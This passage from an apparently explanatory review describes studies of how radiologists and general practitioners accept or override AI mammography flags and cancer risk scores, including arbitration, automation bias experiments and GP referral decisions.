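The readers finished 848 of the 1,345 reviews within 30 seconds and recalled only 7 of those women, 3 of whom had cancer. The share recalled rose with the time spent, to 17% for reviews of one to two minutes. De Vries and colleagues conclude that senior readers were willing to assess the software critically and override it. Speed alone can't show that they were right, and the three-year follow-up for interval cancers isn't available yet. For 4 of the 11 cancers, an arbitrating reader had already considered the woman during routine reading and decided against recall, a decision the service reversed because the software flagged her.

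Readers in GEMINI were told to recall women even for subtle changes, but they still dismissed 96% of the flags. The sample also has gaps, because a computer fault kept the mammograms of nearly 5,000 women from reaching the software and the software could not process about a tenth of the rest. Recall and detection rates were similar for the women affected by the fault.

### Arbitration when software is the second reader

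GEMINI left double reading in place. If software replaces the second radiologist, arbitration becomes the main human check on its flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using mammograms from two London centres in the NHS programme. The study used past cases, so its decisions affected no patients, but readers made every arbitration decision, which researchers had to guess in earlier simulations.

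The researchers studied 45,602 women whose later history they knew. For each woman, they compared the original first and second readers with a workflow in which Google's software replaced the second reader. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of a group of 22 NHS readers examined the images and decided. In the software workflow, these two also saw the software's marks and the first reader's opinion.

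After arbitration, the two workflows performed about equally. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the software and 96.5% with two human readers. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round.

Before arbitration, the software seemed to offer much earlier detection. The first reader or the software had flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round, compared with about 51 flagged by two human readers. The arbiters removed most of this advantage, leaving about 31 flagged cancers with the software and about 21 with two human readers.

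In 93 cases, the arbiters overruled the software's recommendation to recall a woman who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Only 13 of these were cancers that the programme had found at the original screen. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the software had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing at the mark had good grounds to dismiss it, even though the recommendation to recall the woman was correct. In another 20, the software had marked the tumour correctly but had also marked areas without cancer.

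The arbiters also overruled 2,307 (74%) of the software's 3,124 false recalls. Adding the 93 women with cancer brings the total to 2,400 overruled recommendations, or about one cancer per 26. The rate is nearer one in 45 if only correctly located tumours count. By a standard of one cancer per 20 recalls, dismissing these flags was reasonable as a policy, though some of the 93 women would have been diagnosed earlier if they had been recalled.

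Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 wrongly overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all cases that went to arbitration in the software workflow. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cancers that had them. Comparison with earlier images, which justified most dismissals in GEMINI, may therefore also have led readers to dismiss some real tumours, perhaps because these were growing slowly.

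Of the 21 readers who answered a survey after the study, 15 "somewhat trusted" the software's information and only 2 trusted it very much or not at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 mentioned cases with earlier images.

Replacing the second reader also moved work to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall, by 36% and 44% respectively, if one arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's software has also run at 12 NHS sites, but only in the background. Clinicians there therefore had no output to override.

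### When a specialist checks a general radiologist

A safety net for US radiologists who read alone has to involve a second person. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study of one such workflow with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. If a radiologist reading with the software's help decides against recall but the software still rates the examination as suspicious, a breast specialist reviews it, a step called Safeguard Review. In PRAIM, by contrast, the radiologist who saw the alert could reject it alone.

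General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the specialists' 4.76 with the software. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, so they found one additional cancer for every 11 additional recalls, a better yield than their average. Their PPV of recall rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. Specialists showed no significant change in detection or PPV.

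The software's marks and the specialist's review were introduced together, so the gain could have come from either. The software may have helped general radiologists notice tumours, or they may have missed the same tumours as before and a specialist caught them. The researchers compared the results with an earlier standard of care, not a randomised group, and had no data on interval cancers. The lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

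They also acknowledge that radiologists knew about the review and may have changed their recall decisions because of it. A radiologist who expects a specialist to check any suspicious examination can more comfortably let a doubtful one pass, but one who dislikes being corrected might recall more women to avoid correction. An accompanying editorial by Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi questioned how efficient the extra review is.

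## Reader experiments with wrong AI advice

Screening programmes learn of missed cancers late or not at all, so researchers measure automation bias in experiments where they choose the errors. They show radiologists mammograms from women whose outcomes the researchers know, some with wrong advice attached, and count how often the radiologists follow it. Some studies use invented advice, while others use real software and examinations on which it failed.

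Wrong advice can lead a radiologist to make what psychologists call an omission error, which is missing something the automation failed to flag, or a commission error, which is giving up a correct judgement because of a wrong output. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, trace the distinction to Mosier and colleagues. Overlooking an unmarked tumour is an omission error. Dropping a well-founded suspicion because the score is low is a commission error, and so is recalling a healthy woman only because of a false mark.

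### Twelve wrong suggestions out of forty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports the best-known experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that was presented as real. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the average share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly, with standard deviations in brackets.

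| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

On average, inexperienced radiologists therefore got two or three of the 12 right, and very experienced ones got five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to accept a category that was too high, with a mean bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 among the very experienced.

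These figures compare mammograms that had correct advice with mammograms that had wrong advice, not reading with and without advice. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, radiologists would have rated fewer of them correctly anyway, though difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. Ratings also counted as correct only if they matched the exact category. A radiologist who accepted a 2 in place of a 1 was counted as wrong, although both categories send the woman back to routine screening. So the 19.8% doesn't mean that inexperienced radiologists would miss four cancers in five.

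### Cancers that real software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included an unaided reading and used actual errors made by an existing product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with marks on every region that Lunit scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen mammograms of 26 cancers that Lunit marked, 14 cancers that it missed, 14 healthy women with false marks and 6 healthy women with no marks.

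For the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about ten cancers) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it. For the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of these women when they saw the marks.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one explanation for that second result, which would be odd if readers simply followed the software. Without software, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram. With software, the readers saw two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%, and only two of the ten still wanted a recall. A low score next to a mark may reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot.

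Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. Recall fell by about 32 percentage points among the cancers the software missed and by about 18 points among the healthy women with false marks. Every reader did the unaided round first, so a general change of habit between rounds would look the same as an effect of the software. The larger drop among the missed cancers suggests that the absence of a mark caused some of the 32-point drop, but perhaps not all of it.

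The researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. This reasoning is optimistic, given that the median reader's specificity was 39%, which means still recalling eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. Reading also took longer with more marks. AuntMinnie reports a median of 25 seconds for examinations without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

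### Where the readers looked

A radiologist can miss a tumour because she never looked at it, or because she looked at it and thought it harmless. The final decision is the same in both cases, but an eye-tracking camera can help to tell them apart. Researchers count fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one place.

On cancers that the software missed, readers in Taib and colleagues' study made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. On examinations with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie reports the second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks.) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers calling the first result "reduced search effort" and the second "a quicker, more superficial review." Correct advice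 did not change how readers fixated.

The differences are statistically significant but tiny. Over a 30-second reading, 0.44 fixations per second is about 13 fixations, and 0.47 is about 14. One fewer fixation seems a weak explanation for missing four or five cancers out of 14. A rate for the whole examination also can't show whether the reader looked at the tumour. She may have searched less, or she may have seen the tumour, been unsure about it, and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

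An earlier eye-tracking study found a benefit from the same sort of change. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without software. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with software detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, but it is efficient only if the tumour is in a marked area, and none of the 14 cancers in the British experiment was.

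### A reading list that is half cancers

Experiments need many cancers to get a result from a few hundred readings, and this may change how radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined this along with the effect of software. The study used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening in Stockholm, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom were co-authors, shared the double reading and held consensus discussions, first without software and six weeks later with Lunit's scores and marks. The radiologists did not know what proportion of the women had cancer.

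| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without software | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with software | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original readers had, and recalled far more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their threshold for suspicion. That is plausible, but other differences may also have contributed. The original readers were different people, they knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, and their recalls had consequences for the women.

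When they used the software, the radiologists moved towards its balance of sensitivity and specificity. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had previously missed, while false recalls fell from 124 to 53. Individual readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image would produce changes in both directions, so the software probably caused most of the changes. About two-thirds of the 168 changes were correct, and the other 57 dismissed a cancer.

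Readers mostly withdrew flags on examinations they had been unsure about. Among examinations rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, readers in one of the two reading positions (first or second) withdrew 30% of their flags, and those in the other withdrew 48%. Among examinations rated 4 or 5, the two groups together withdrew only seven flags. First readers also withdrew 29% of their flags for architectural distortions, a subtle sign in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, but only 8% for calcifications.

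Al-Bazzaz and colleagues separate two effects that are both called automation bias. In one, the software shifts the reader's threshold, so misses and false alarms move in opposite directions. In the other, the reader accepts wrong advice and makes more mistakes of every kind. Their results and those of Taib and colleagues look largely like the first effect. Dratsch and colleagues' results look like the second, since the radiologists accepted suggestions that were too high and did badly overall when the advice was wrong.

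The same software can lower sensitivity in an experiment but raise it in a screening programme, because the effect of a shift depends on where the reader starts. In the experiment, radiologists initially recalled a third of the healthy women, and the software led them to recall fewer. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had flagged 64% of the cancers before consensus and the software flagged 69%, both at 96% specificity. A shift towards the software's assessments would therefore raise detection slightly in that setting.

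### Whether experience protects

Very experienced radiologists did better than beginners in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment but still got more than half of the wrong-advice cases wrong. Another experiment found closer to full protection against wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with the AI's estimated risk of malignancy as a percentage. For each case, half the residents saw a sensible estimate and half saw one wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

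Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. In malignant cases, they were right 92% of the time with a sensible estimate and 48% with one that was too low. Accuracy among residents in their last two years, who had completed a breast rotation, fell only from 90.7% with sensible estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones. The senior residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3.

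Wrong advice was easier to spot in this task than it would be when reading a mammogram. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so a senior resident could see at once that the description and the percentage didn't match. On a real image, she would first have to find the lesion. The planted errors were also large, with a median of 41 percentage points. Smaller errors may be harder to catch and therefore more dangerous.

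Older research on computer-aided detection, the software that marked mammograms before the current generation, even suggests the opposite. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and others in which the marks raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. Bad advice can make a reader miss a tumour only if the reader would have found it unaided. Taib and colleagues' experienced readers had found most of the 14 difficult cancers on their own, so bad advice could greatly reduce the number they detected.

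### Before, during or after the reader's own judgement

Designers can choose when the radiologist sees the AI output. In MASAI, the score was visible from the start and the marks came after a first look, whereas PRAIM's alerts appeared only after the radiologist had called the examination normal. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites work by Kunar, Drew and their colleagues suggesting that people rely too much on marks, but less so when the marks appear after a first decision than when they are there from the start.

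Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan compared showing radiologists AI advice before and after they made an initial judgement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They read first unaided, then with a suggested category, then with the category and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered suggestions before making an initial judgement and half after.

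| Planted errors that radiologists followed | Suggestion first | Suggestion after own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Category and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Waiting to show the suggestion until radiologists had made a first judgement made almost no difference. The benefit may be even smaller than the table suggests, because the two columns measure slightly different things. When the suggestion came first, the figure includes errors that some radiologists would have made without it, which inflates the result. When it came second, the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist abandoned a correct first judgement, which lowers the figure by excluding radiologists who were already wrong.

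The two lines of research can both be right. Delaying the AI's advice should help most against omission errors, because the radiologist has already searched the whole image before a mark can draw her attention. Delay can do little for a radiologist who has found the lesion and is hesitating between two adjacent categories, as in Milan, because the advice can sway her in either direction whenever it arrives.

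Readers' own reasons for changing their minds support this split. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with software. They gave various reasons for changing the BI-RADS category, including that the software had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the software more than themselves.

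### Heatmaps, stated confidence and training

The heatmaps in Milan seem to have roughly halved the harm from wrong AI suggestions. After adjustment, the odds of following a wrong suggestion shown first fell to 0.56 times their earlier value (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The raw counts imply a larger fall, to about 0.38 times. The least experienced radiologists improved most, and the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

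There are two reasons to be cautious about the heatmap results. The heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and may have grown warier of the suggestions. The researchers also changed the category but, as far as the description shows, left the heatmap as the software produced it, so a radiologist could catch the planted error by noticing that the two didn't match. If real software misses a tumour, its heatmap will probably miss it too. Pesapane himself is less enthusiastic about heatmaps than his results might suggest, and warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the software looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

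An explanation can also help only if the radiologist looks at it. In the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists had to press a button to see heatmaps, and the researchers recorded how often and for how long each person opened them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite this study as finding that wrong advice led radiologists to miss 16% of cancers.

After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch proposed that software should display the probability of each output, according to RSNA. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a similar idea on 200 suspicious masses, about half of them malignant, and reported that radiologists performed better when shown a heatmap, the algorithm's certainty, or both. This is weak evidence that readers resist bad advice, because the improvement could come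 from following good advice more often. Wrong advice could also do more damage when it is displayed with high certainty. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study in which well-argued explanations from language models helped readers accept correct advice but may also have made them rely on incorrect advice.

Warnings alone appear to do little to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed such advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

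Training is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. Senior residents resisted wrong percentages better than junior ones, but this may reflect their additional years in radiology, and nobody had randomly assigned them to a course on automation bias. Pesapane recommends teaching residents to form an opinion before opening the software's output and to write one line whenever they and the software disagree. These habits take little effort and may well be sensible, but none of the experiments here tested whether teaching them reduces errors.

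### How far the results carry into screening

The drop in these experiments is a poor guide to how many cancers a programme would miss, because that also depends on how often the software is wrong. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%) in Taib and colleagues' test set. In the Norwegian review of 949 cancers found by double reading, 69 (7%) had scores below Transpara's top category, which would be about four cancers per 10,000 women in a programme that finds 60. If seeing the software's output cut a reader's chance of finding each of those four from 71% to 39%, she would miss one or two more cancers per 10,000 women.

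For comparison, screening found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women in MASAI's software group than in its control group, and that figure already reflects any automation bias among the readers. The estimate mixes two products with different thresholds, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Still, it explains how an alarming laboratory result and a reassuring trial result can both be correct.

Other differences could make readers defer to software more in practice than in experiments. Dratsch and colleagues used 10 correct suggestions to build trust, while a radiologist in a screening service may see thousands of low scores in a row for women who turn out to be healthy. Hall notes that Taib and colleagues' readers had little previous experience with software support. Nearly half of the outputs in their set were also wrong, which could easily have made them suspicious.

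Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard visual search researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that rarity itself makes people miss more targets. Cancer prevalence was 67% in the British test set, but Wolfe puts it at about 0.4% in North American screening. A reader working through a list of low-scoring examinations faces an even lower prevalence, which no experiment with 60 or 200 mammograms can reproduce.

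The lack of real patients probably matters most for false alarms. A needless recall in an experiment causes no patient any worry, and readers in Stockholm and Britain recalled healthy women at rates that no screening programme would tolerate. Software therefore had plenty of room to reduce false alarms in these experiments, but would have very little in a service where specificity is already 98%.

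Readers may also treat a flag differently when it affects whether a woman is recalled. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and others in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. But the ScreenTrustCAD panel, deciding about actual women, was much less likely to act on a flag from the software than on one from a single radiologist.

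## General practice: experiments, interviews and trials of cancer risk tools

General practitioners (GPs) use cancer risk scores to help decide whether to refer people with symptoms, such as rectal bleeding or coughing up blood, to a specialist. This use is separate from screening, which finds fewer than 10% of new cancers in the UK, according to Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues (2023) in *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness*. Most of the others are found because of symptoms, usually in general practice.

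In experiments with GPs, researchers record each doctor's risk estimate and referral decision separately, before and after showing the score. This lets them distinguish doctors who reject the score from those who accept it but do not change their decision.

### From a symptom to a percentage

British GPs have two main kinds of tool. Risk assessment tools (RATs), which Willie Hamilton's group at the University of Exeter developed, give the share of patients with a symptom who have a particular cancer. For a person aged 40 or over who coughs up blood, the risk of lung cancer is 2.4%. If she has also lost weight, it is 9.2%, and if she comes back coughing up blood again, 17%. The weight loss multiplies the odds of cancer by about four.

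GPs first had these figures on paper, calendars and mouse mats. The electronic versions (eRATs) look them up automatically. Every day the software checks the symptoms and blood tests coded in the past year for each patient aged 40 or over. If the risk of any cancer it covers is 2% or more, a prompt showing the percentage appears when the GP opens the patient's record. The GP can then add more symptoms in a "symptom checker", which recalculates the risk.

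QCancer takes more of the patient's background into account. For bowel cancer, it combines age, sex, smoking, alcohol, diabetes and family history with symptoms and signs such as weight loss, a change in bowel habit and anaemia. Its developers used the records of 2.5 million patients to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with a later cancer diagnosis.

### The 3% threshold

A GP in England who suspects cancer can refer the patient on an urgent pathway, long known as the "two-week wait" because a specialist was supposed to see the patient within two weeks. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the national clinical guidelines, set the threshold for these referrals at a 3% risk of cancer. Among patients who just meet this threshold, about 33 referrals lead to one cancer diagnosis, compared with ten among patients with a 10% risk.

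Many GPs seem not to know the 3% risk threshold for referral. The guideline lists symptoms and ages, so GPs can follow it without estimating a percentage. In one experiment on referral, only four of the 94 GPs who wrote comments at the end mentioned the 3%.

The eRAT prompt appears at a risk of 2% so that the GP can ask about other symptoms before deciding. A patient whose only recorded symptom is coughing up blood, with a risk of 2.4%, would trigger the prompt but fall below 3%.

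### Twenty invented patients, before and after the score

Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, recruited 157 GPs from 124 English practices. They wrote descriptions of 20 patients with possible bowel cancer, whose QCancer scores ranged from 0.6% to 57%. For each patient, the GP went through four steps:

1. Estimate how many out of 100 patients like this one have bowel cancer, and give a range.
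2. Rate the likelihood of making an urgent referral now, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely).
3. See the description again, with the algorithm's estimate next to the GP's own.
4. Revise the answers or enter them again unchanged.

The GPs assessed ten patients in one session and ten in another, at least a day later. The researchers did not name the algorithm or mention the 3% threshold. Half of the GPs, chosen at random, first read how the developers had built and tested the algorithm, including that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time.

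The GPs' first estimates were higher than QCancer's in 70% of cases and lower in 23%. After seeing the score, they moved their estimates towards it by 10 percentage points on average. They changed their referral rating in 808 of 3,140 cases (26%), but switched between referring and not referring in only 95 (3%).

The table, calculated from the published counts, shows what happened to the GPs' first answers. An answer "fits" if the GP was likely to refer a patient with a QCancer score of 3% or more, or unlikely to refer one with a lower score.

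| First answer | Number | Fits after the score | Uncertain after the score | Doesn't fit after the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the 3% threshold | 1,982 | 1,907 | 57 | 18 |
| Uncertain | 418 | 163 | 219 | 36 |
| Doesn't fit | 740 | 77 | 105 | 558 |

After GPs saw the score, the share of their answers that were consistent with the threshold rose from 63% to 68%, and most of this change came from GPs who had been uncertain. GPs who had already made a decision that conflicted with the threshold reversed it in only 10% of cases and kept it in 75%.

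The experiment can't quite show that this was under-reliance, although it looks like it. The patients were invented, so there were no real diagnoses to check the decisions against, and a decision counted as appropriate if it agreed with the algorithm's score. A GP could also accept a score of 2% and still want to refer, because they applied a lower threshold than the one used to judge their decision, which nobody had mentioned. On the other hand, the researchers built the descriptions from QCancer's list of risk factors and symptoms, so the GPs had few chances to spot a "broken leg" that the algorithm had missed.

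The score had more influence when it was higher than the GP's estimate. The odds that a GP would change the rating were nearly three times as high after an underestimate as after an overestimate. The counts suggest that GPs became more inclined to refer in about 46% of the cases they had underestimated, and less inclined in about 22% of those they had overestimated. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of counts, and these percentages use the set that fits its other results.) Some GPs commented that they took a high score seriously but often ignored a low one to be safe. Because overestimates were much more common, the share of patients whom GPs were likely to refer still fell slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%.

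Reading a description of the algorithm's accuracy had no detectable effect on GPs' decisions. Of the 80 GPs who read it, 72 said they would trust the algorithm's estimates, and at the end this group rated the algorithm slightly more favourably than the others did. GPs' stated trust in a score is evidently a poor guide to whether they will act on it.

GPs also seemed to learn from the scores. Their first estimates differed from QCancer's by an average of 17.3 percentage points in the first session and 15.7 in the second. Kostopoulou and colleagues think the scores could help train GPs, and several GPs wrote that they had learned how much particular symptoms mattered. But every GP saw the scores, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to giving percentages, and the 1.6-point improvement is small compared with the remaining gap.

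The design may also have made the GPs less willing to change their estimates than they would be in practice. They had to give their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and the researchers suspect that without this anchor they would have relied more on the algorithm. The Milan mammography experiment gives only weak support for that, since it made almost no difference there whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own judgement.

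### Why the same risk can lead to different decisions

Two GPs who agree on a patient's risk can still disagree about what to do. Psychologists therefore distinguish between a doctor's ability to tell which patients need a referral and the doctor's general inclination to refer, which they call response bias.

*Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments by the same group, one on bowel cancer and the other on cancers of the upper digestive tract. In total, 165 of the GPs took part in both, about a year apart. How well a GP discriminated in one experiment did not predict how well they discriminated in the other. But GPs who were more inclined to refer for one type of cancer were also more inclined to refer for the other, so willingness to refer looks like a fairly stable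 trait.

A simple formula shows why this matters for risk scores. Let *B* be the benefit of referring someone who has cancer, compared with sending them home, and *C* the cost of referring someone who doesn't. If *p* is the probability of cancer, referral is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

p > C / (B + C).

A threshold of 3% implies that *B* is about 32 times *C*. A GP who would accept 90 needless referrals to find one cancer has a threshold of about 1.1%, and one who would accept only ten has a threshold of about 9.1%.

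Suppose both GPs think a patient has a 20% risk, then see a score of 5% and fully accept it. The first still refers, because 5% is far above 1.1%, but the second no longer does. The score corrected both estimates equally but changed only one decision. If we saw only the decisions, we might wrongly conclude that the first GP had ignored the score. Correcting an estimate often doesn't change the decision, because an estimate can be far too high and still lead to the right referral.

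In the 2025 study, 200 GPs judged nine invented patients from the same series, before and after seeing the QCancer score. This time they chose a category of risk, from negligible to high, instead of a percentage. After seeing the score, they kept the same judgement of risk in 65% of cases and the same inclination to refer in 75%. They became less inclined to refer in 268 cases and more inclined in 176.

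The researchers then asked the GPs about their values. GPs who saw more benefit to patients in a referral were more likely to refer, and this was the strongest association. Benefits and harms to the health service or society also mattered, but the consequences for the GP or the practice had no detectable influence. The association with patient benefit halved when the researchers adjusted for how high the GP judged the risk to be. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than a needless referral also referred slightly more. Seeing the score did not significantly weaken any of these associations.

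The GPs said they would refer a median of 33 people without cancer to find one with it, almost exactly the official standard, but 34 of the 200 said 90 or more. These answers did not clearly predict which GPs referred more. Kostopoulou and colleagues think that doctors decide by rough principles such as "better safe than sorry" rather than by exact ratios. If so, the formula describes the logic of a threshold better than it describes how GPs think. The GPs also answered the questions about values after judging the patients, so some may have fitted their stated values to the decisions they had just made.

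This study and the earlier one suggest that giving GPs better risk percentages will do little to make their referrals more alike. GPs would probably also need to agree on a referral threshold. An explicit recommendation attached to the score might help, but neither experiment tested one.

### What GPs say about the prompts

Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, interviewed 18 GPs who were using eRATs with real patients in a large trial called ERICA. The GPs liked the idea and described the prompts as extra armour against missing a cancer, protecting the doctor as well as the patient.

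GPs also found the prompts burdensome. A prompt appears whether or not the GP has thought of cancer, and often before the patient has explained why she came. One GP described needing "three heads" to follow the computer, the patient and their own thoughts at once. Some felt that the prompts pushed clinical judgement aside, and one wondered who was now responsible. GPs also expected to stop noticing the prompts over time, which researchers call alert fatigue.

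Many prompts seemed redundant to them, for three reasons.

- The patient had already had tests for the cancer in question, or was waiting for them. Dismissing such a prompt is a sound broken-leg override.
- The GP had a more likely explanation for the symptoms. This is a weaker reason than it looks. The 2.4% risk for coughing up blood is an average over all patients with that symptom, including the many who have a harmless explanation. An alternative diagnosis should lower the estimate only if it is more convincing than the average patient's.
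- The GP had coded the symptom because it was already a worry. The software can use only coded symptoms, and GPs said that they code irregularly and rarely bother with something as common as diarrhoea. The prompts therefore tend to appear for patients whose GP is already suspicious, and to stay silent about symptoms that nobody thought worth coding.

GPs disagreed about whether to share the risk score with the patient. Some thought they had a duty to because the risk is the patient's own, and a few found that sharing it helped them explain a referral. More felt that percentages would confuse or frighten people and preferred to talk about the symptoms behind the score.

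Experience is unlikely to teach GPs which prompts to trust. Burns and colleagues point out that most patients at the 3% threshold don't have cancer, whether or not the GP refers them. At a risk of 2%, if a GP dismissed every prompt, 49 out of 50 of those patients would not have cancer.

All 18 participants had agreed to be interviewed and had started using the tools fairly recently. The study included no GPs who ignored the software altogether, as its authors acknowledge.

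### Prompts in daily use

Clinicians may most often disregard cancer risk tools by never using them. *Cancer Risk Assessment Tools Used Less in General Practice* (Rachamanti, 2019) reports a survey of 476 British GPs in which a third of practices had access to such tools, and only about half of those were likely to use them. In the 2022 vignette experiment, 47 of the 157 GPs knew of a cancer risk calculator in their practice's computer system, and 19 of them never used it.

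Some of the tools in that survey are used only if the GP remembers to open them. Prompts appear automatically, but they don't reach everyone either. Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration*, chose 13 practices from the ERICA trial because GPs there were actively using eRATs, but only about half of the GPs in these practices used the tools. The share of consultations that involved a prompt ranged from 0.1% to 6% across practices.

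The software recorded about 6,100 alerts in these practices, but the researchers could match alerts to only about 1,100 consultations. Some of the difference arises because one consultation can trigger several alerts. Another major reason is that GPs open records for other tasks on days when they are not seeing patients. Alerts that appear during paperwork are presumably easy to ignore.

Consultations with a prompt lasted about four minutes longer than others, a large increase for an appointment of about ten minutes. The prompt may not have caused all of the increase, because the analysis did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and people with possible cancer symptoms probably need more time anyway. Half-day sessions that included a prompt were not significantly longer than other sessions.

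None of these studies counted how many prompts GPs read and dismissed, or how many of the dismissed patients had cancer. A US trial gives indirect evidence that prompts alone can achieve very little. MLO's *Primary care reminder plus patient outreach intervention improved rates of follow-up* (2023) describes the trial of 11,980 patients at 44 practices who were overdue for follow-up after an abnormal cancer screening test. According to Radiology Business, 22.9% of patients got their follow-up within 120 days under usual care, compared with 22.7% when only a reminder in the electronic record was added and 31% when staff also contacted patients. The reminders concerned known abnormal results rather than a calculated risk, so the need to act should have been clearer than it is with an eRAT.

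### ERICA

Earlier research on whether RATs help patients is mixed. In one study, GPs ordered more tests and diagnosed more cancers after their practices received the tools. In a randomised trial, an education package that included the tools had no effect on the time to diagnosis.

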